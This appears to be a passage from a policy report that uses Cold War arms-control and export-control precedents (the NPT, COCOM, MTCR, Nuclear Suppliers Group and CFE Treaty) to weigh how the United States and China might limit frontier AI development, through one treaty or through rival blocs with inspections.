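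The second sentence of the clause matters most to an ally because it holds the two powers to the same limit as everyone else, as Scher and colleagues' cap would. Without it, the two powers could keep improving their models for as long as the treaty lasts.

The NPT allowed the nuclear powers it recognised to keep building up their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race after 1968, and Timerbaev cites an estimate that together they had 60,000 to 80,000 warheads at the peak. But a few hundred Soviet warheads could already destroy West Germany, so thousands more changed West Germany's position less than the first few hundred had. Nobody knows of a similar point in AI after which further advances matter less, so Japan might accept a neighbour's status and find that neighbour far stronger ten years later.

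A short term would reduce this risk. In 1966 the American official Adrian Fisher proposed that the NPT should last only five or ten years, with a conference to decide on its renewal, partly to make the treaty easier for West Germany to accept. The final treaty set the first decision on renewal after 25 years. A West German spokesman called that "rather long", and Brazilian officials feared a technological freeze. For AI, even five years would be long if the holders kept advancing, and Japan would need a real chance of catching up if it left when the term ended. A longer term would be easier to accept if the limit also bound the holders.

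The other drafting device, letting states deposit their ratifications in different capitals, would be less useful for an AI treaty. American allies already have diplomatic relations with Beijing, so they do not need a separate capital to join. Japan might still prefer to deposit its ratification in Washington, and Pakistan in Beijing, for the sake of appearances. Taiwan is the main exception, and the 1963 test ban treaty offers a precedent for the declaration that Scher and colleagues suggest. The United States still regards the authorities on Taiwan as bound by that treaty, although it no longer recognises them as a government.

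### Whether the precedent defeats the claim

The NPT shows that rival alliances can join one treaty with unequal rights. West Germany and Japan accepted the privilege of a power they feared, under a text that did not require them to call that privilege deserved. Rivalry between alliances therefore does not by itself make a universal two-holder regime impossible.

Such a regime is still unlikely for AI, because the conditions that helped in 1968 are mostly missing. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the NPT and negotiated it together, while in 2026 the White House opposes global AI governance. The NPT could also safely take effect before West Germany and Japan joined. It did so in March 1970, after its three depositaries and 40 other states had ratified it, and West Germany had already promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could not safely go seven or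 eight years without the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, whose companies make equipment and memory that frontier AI needs.

The NPT is a much stronger precedent for a treaty that also limits the AI powers than for one that lets them keep advancing, because the NPT's members accepted an inequality whose worst effects they had already seen.

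## Whether two rival systems of restraint could work

If a single treaty is not possible, the United States and China could still each try to restrain their own partners. During and after the Cold War, governments set up several groups to control dangerous technology. One side ran some of these alone, while others included both sides, who quarrelled over exceptions.

The groupings limited what their members sold but did not themselves require members to give up the technology. They are therefore better evidence about whether a bloc could withhold chips than about whether its members would go without frontier AI.

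### COCOM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) began work in January 1950 with the United States and six West European countries. Canada, West Germany and Japan soon joined. Members agreed not to sell certain goods to communist countries, including weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. COCOM had no treaty and no power to punish a member.

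American aid at first kept the allies in the embargo. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that American aid to Western Europe in 1949 came to $6.3 billion, more than three times Western Europe's trade with the East. An American law threatened to cut off aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods, though Washington never did so. By 1955 trade with the East was worth more than the aid. By then the embargo list had shrunk from 285 items in January 1952 to 170, and it fell to 118 in 1958.

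Allies resisted most when Washington wanted stricter rules than they did. During the Korean War, members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. In April 1957 the United States agreed to ease the China controls under British and Japanese pressure, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*. Britain wanted to go further, and on 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told parliament that Britain would apply the same lists to both countries and expected most other members to follow (Hansard (1957)). The stricter China list ended that year.

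The United States had more success with West Germany, the ally that depended on it most. In November 1962 Washington asked its allies to stop selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. The West German government made its companies cancel existing contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe. Many Europeans suspected that Washington was really protecting American oil companies.

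Members could also ask COCOM to approve individual sales of embargoed goods, and any member could block a request. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, although it had submitted 419 of the 1,087 requests itself. French and German officials complained that American reviews were slow and that American companies seemed to benefit from the delays. A US-led AI bloc would face the same suspicion if Washington stopped a Dutch sale to China and then approved an American one.

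The best-known leak came from companies in two loyal member states. From 1981 Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union eight advanced milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how both companies got export licences by understating the equipment's capabilities to their governments. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Chip exporters could deceive licensing officials in a similar way by giving a false buyer or purpose.

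COCOM also had little power over countries outside it. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the same goods and cooperated informally, but not always predictably. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) notes that outsiders faced no real penalty for refusing to cooperate, and that most members rarely restricted sales of controlled goods to non-target countries. A buyer in such a country could resell the goods to a target.

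COCOM nonetheless lasted until 1994. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* argues that it worked partly because the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West. China now trades with almost everyone, so American allies have far more to lose by restricting sales to it.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to limit exports of missiles and unmanned aircraft. It is an informal association with common guidelines, which single out missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

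China promised to follow the guidelines in 1992 and again in 1994, and each time the United States lifted sanctions. Reports then emerged of Chinese missile technology going to Pakistan. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reports that the United States again lifted sanctions and agreed to consider letting Chinese companies launch American satellites.

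China's controls became more specific. Arms Control Today reports that the November 2000 promise used the MTCR's figures for range and payload, and that in August 2002 Beijing published a list of goods that exporters needed permission to sell. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) says that China "borrowed" the regime's guidelines when it wrote these rules.

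Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime still declined to admit China in October 2004 because they doubted it met their standards (Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*). China's application remained under review when NTI last updated its page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* in April 2026.

The MTCR shows that a rival can adopt the other side's technical limits without joining its organisation. Beijing could likewise tell its partners not to train models above a limit Washington had chosen, without either government having to recognise the other's bloc. But copying a rule gives the other side no way to check compliance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, supporters of China's application argued that membership would give Washington more knowledge of China's missile programme and more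 influence over it. Opponents could cite the transfers to Pakistan as a reason not to trust China with membership.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group included both superpowers from the start. Its seven founders in 1975 were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. They agreed on conditions for nuclear exports so that a country refused by one supplier could not simply turn to another.

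Each superpower also restrained its own partners. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) describes how the United States stopped South Korea from buying a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. Washington threatened to end supplies for a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in the country. It put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. These are the closest precedents for a leading power restraining its own partners, and in both cases Washington could withhold protection as well as technology.

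Verdier argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty alone was enough for states that gave up little by joining. States with more to lose had to be brought in with individual deals or threats, and the superpowers excluded and sometimes punished those with the most to lose. An AI bloc would probably have to work this way too. Singapore might join on standard terms, while South Korea would want its own deal.

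China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. Four years later, the United States wanted the group to make an exception for India, which it saw as an increasingly important partner. The group's rules barred most nuclear sales to countries such as India, which had nuclear weapons and did not admit inspectors to all its nuclear plants. In return for the exception, India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to follow the group's export rules, according to the NSG's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008).

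All members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including China, approved the exception on 6 September 2008, a decision the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) describes as a consensus. The peace organisation WILPF condemned the "strong-arm pressure" that it said Washington had put on six governments that opposed the deal.

Before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China had built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second. In 2010 it confirmed plans for two more, arguing that an older agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, but China went ahead without asking the group for an exception. Pakistan accepted international inspection of the reactors, so the sales did not directly support its weapons programme, but they showed that a member could decide for itself when the group's rules applied.

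The United States and China then disagreed about whether India should join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington had said in 2010 that it intended to support India's full membership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. When the members met in Seoul that June, China insisted that new members must have joined the NPT, which neither applicant had done. The group decides by consensus, so India was not admitted.

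Both powers stayed in the group despite these disputes, and most nuclear trade still followed its rules. The exceptions went to two countries that already had nuclear weapons. An exception for a country close to building its first frontier model would do more damage, because it would create a new developer.

### What two unconnected blocs would achieve

Two rival systems of restraint could limit the number of frontier developers even if the United States and China had no agreement with each other. They would mostly do this by keeping new projects from reaching the frontier, such as a more ambitious successor to Japan's Noetra, since few other countries are close to it now.

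Fewer developers would mean fewer places to steal a model from. Suppose twelve organisations would otherwise have frontier models, each with a 5% chance per year of having a model stolen. If the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be 46%. With four developers, it would be 19%.

That benefit depends on how the remaining developers behave. If the four neglected security because they were racing, and the yearly risk for each rose above about 14%, the total risk would be higher than with twelve careful developers. Criminals also don't need to steal a model that has been published, so a Chinese-led bloc would do little to keep dangerous models from them if its leading companies continued to release their best ones.

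Competition for partners could also spread the technology. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their secrecy and shared nuclear technology with allies, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller. The recipients included France and China, both of which later built nuclear weapons. The two superpowers then helped create the IAEA to put safeguards on such assistance. A leading AI power can share more safely by letting a partner use a model without handing over the parameters. But if Beijing offered Pakistan its own copy of a model, Washington might feel pressure to offer Japan the same.

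A country outside both blocs could also exploit their rivalry. If Washington refused to sell chips to India until India promised restraint, India could ask Beijing instead. Beijing might agree in order to weaken India's ties with the United States, even though China and India have fought over their border.

Two unconnected blocs would not slow the United States or China, and inspectors from one bloc would have no right to visit the other. If Pakistan were in China's bloc, Washington would have to rely on intelligence to find out whether it was training a frontier model. Washington could complain to Beijing if it found evidence, but Beijing would have broken no promise to Washington.

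| | Unconnected blocs | Linked blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers | Lower | Lower |
| Pace of the US and China | Unlimited | Limited if they agree on a cap |
| Countries outside both blocs | Can seek chips from either power | Could lose both suppliers if the powers cooperate |
| Inspection of the rival's partners | None | Possible if both powers allow it |
| Exceptions for a partner | The rival can protest or do the same | The rival can object under the agreement |

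### What Washington and Beijing would have to agree

Linked blocs would need a common definition of the models that partners may not build. If China counted only the initial training run and the United States also counted later training, Pakistan could lawfully build something that Japan could not. The limit would also need regular revision as training methods improved. A consensus rule can obstruct such revisions, as it did in COCOM. In one dispute, France would accept a compromise on two electronic products only if the United States gave way on three others, so all five stayed under embargo (Office of the Historian's *349. Editorial Note*).

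The two powers would also have to limit themselves. They would find it easier to agree to withhold frontier models and very large chip clusters from everyone else than to cap their own training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers how the United States and China could check each other, predicts that verification would be much easier if the rules covered only the most capable systems.

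Finally, the two powers would have to agree on how to treat countries outside both blocs. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue that nuclear weapons stayed rare because the superpowers colluded to coerce some states, and that they could do so only because most other states complied voluntarily. For AI, a similar arrangement would mean that if India refused to join either bloc, neither power would sell it the chips for a frontier model. The United States and China would each have to give up a chance to win India over, which neither did in the disputes over nuclear exports.

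### Who would inspect whose allies

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is the closest precedent for linking two rival blocs. It divided 22 states into two groups, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and gave each group the same limits. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) sets these at 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 pieces of artillery, along with limits on aircraft and helicopters. The members of each group then divided its allowance among themselves.

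All 22 states signed the same treaty, which grouped them by the earlier alliance treaties they had signed. This made it partly a universal agreement and partly an agreement between blocs. No state was asked to endorse the other alliance.

The CFE Treaty's inspections were designed to take place mainly between its two groups of states. The *Protocol on Inspection* let any member inspect any other, but no state could make more than five inspections a year of another member of its own group. Each group decided how to divide its inspections among its members. Inspectors could spend up to 48 hours at a declared site, and the host could limit or refuse access to sensitive places. Germany therefore had to admit Russian inspectors and could send its own to Russian bases. Members had carried out about 6,000 inspections by 2008 and removed more than 52,000 pieces of equipment, according to the Arms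 Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

A similar arrangement for AI would give Japan more than the draft by Scher and colleagues does, because Japanese inspectors could visit a data centre in Shanghai. Chinese inspectors could also visit one in Tokyo, but only for two days, and Japan might find that easier to accept than a resident Chinese official.

Inspectors can count tanks in a single visit, but a training run can start after they leave. Short visits would therefore work only alongside meters that keep recording while inspectors are away.

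The CFE treaty's groups also became outdated as countries changed sides. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by the time the treaty took effect in 1992. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, but the treaty still placed them in the eastern group. That year the members signed a revised version, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says would have replaced the limits on groups with limits on each country.

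The revised treaty never took effect. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia met its commitments to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia complained that four new NATO members, including the three Baltic states, were under no limits, because the original treaty had no procedure for them to join. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended theirs.

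An AI agreement would need rules from the start for countries that belong to both blocs or leave one. If Kazakhstan belonged to both, the United States and China would have to decide whose limit its data centres counted against. If Kazakhstan left one bloc, the other would have to take over inspections before Kazakhstan could start a large training run uninspected.

### When a leading power excuses its partner

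Suppose American inspectors found that a South Korean company had trained a model above the limit. Washington could cut off its chips, as it once threatened to cut off supplies for a South Korean reactor. But Seoul might respond by moving closer to Beijing, and Washington might decide that the alliance mattered more than the violation.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States put aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to the programme but "will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted by the historian Hal Brands in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017). China could similarly excuse a Pakistani AI project if it needed Pakistan's help against India.

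One safeguard would be to require both powers to approve any exception. This would prevent secret exceptions, but it might lead to trades in which Washington accepted an exception for Pakistan and Beijing accepted one for South Korea. Pakistan and South Korea would then both have frontier models, which the two powers were supposed to prevent.

Group limits like those in the CFE treaty offer a stronger safeguard. Suppose each bloc could use 100 units of computing power a year for large training runs. If Washington let a South Korean company use 10 units, American companies would have only 90 left, which would give them a commercial reason to oppose the exception. But the limit would also tempt Washington to hide a South Korean violation, so Chinese inspectors would need some access to South Korean data centres.

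Each power would also have to promise not to supply a partner that the other had cut off. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how similar nuclear cooperation has broken down. Russia and China once supported sanctions on Iran and North Korea but now resist them, partly because relations among the great powers have worsened and partly because Russia needs weapons for its war in Ukraine. The United States also weakened this cooperation by leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

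### When a split could lead to one regime

Two blocs could move towards a single regime if both used the same limit and each gained the right to inspect some of the other's partners. Countries outside both blocs could then join the inspection system directly, as the revised CFE treaty would have allowed. Belfield's proposed agreement between rivals could be a first step, but it would have to cover China's partners as well as China.

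COCOM offers a partial example. As the Cold War ended, its members set up a forum with former communist countries undertaking major reforms, and offered to relax controls on them if they adopted their own export controls. *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), an archive's summary of a British diplomatic file, adds that the United States argued against admitting China and Vietnam. The forum therefore brought in countries that were ceasing to be adversaries, which is much easier than including a current rival.

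The split would become harder to undo if each power's partners came to rely on its models and chips while each power used its bloc mainly to gain an advantage over its rival. The American bloc would be especially likely to develop this way, because Washington already uses chip controls to hold China back. China would have little reason to help enforce limits on Pakistan if the same chip companies and inspectors were also trying to slow Chinese laboratories. Washington would probably have to separate enforcing those limits from slowing China, for example by promising not to use information from AI inspections to tighten export controls. China would still want proof that the United States was keeping that promise.
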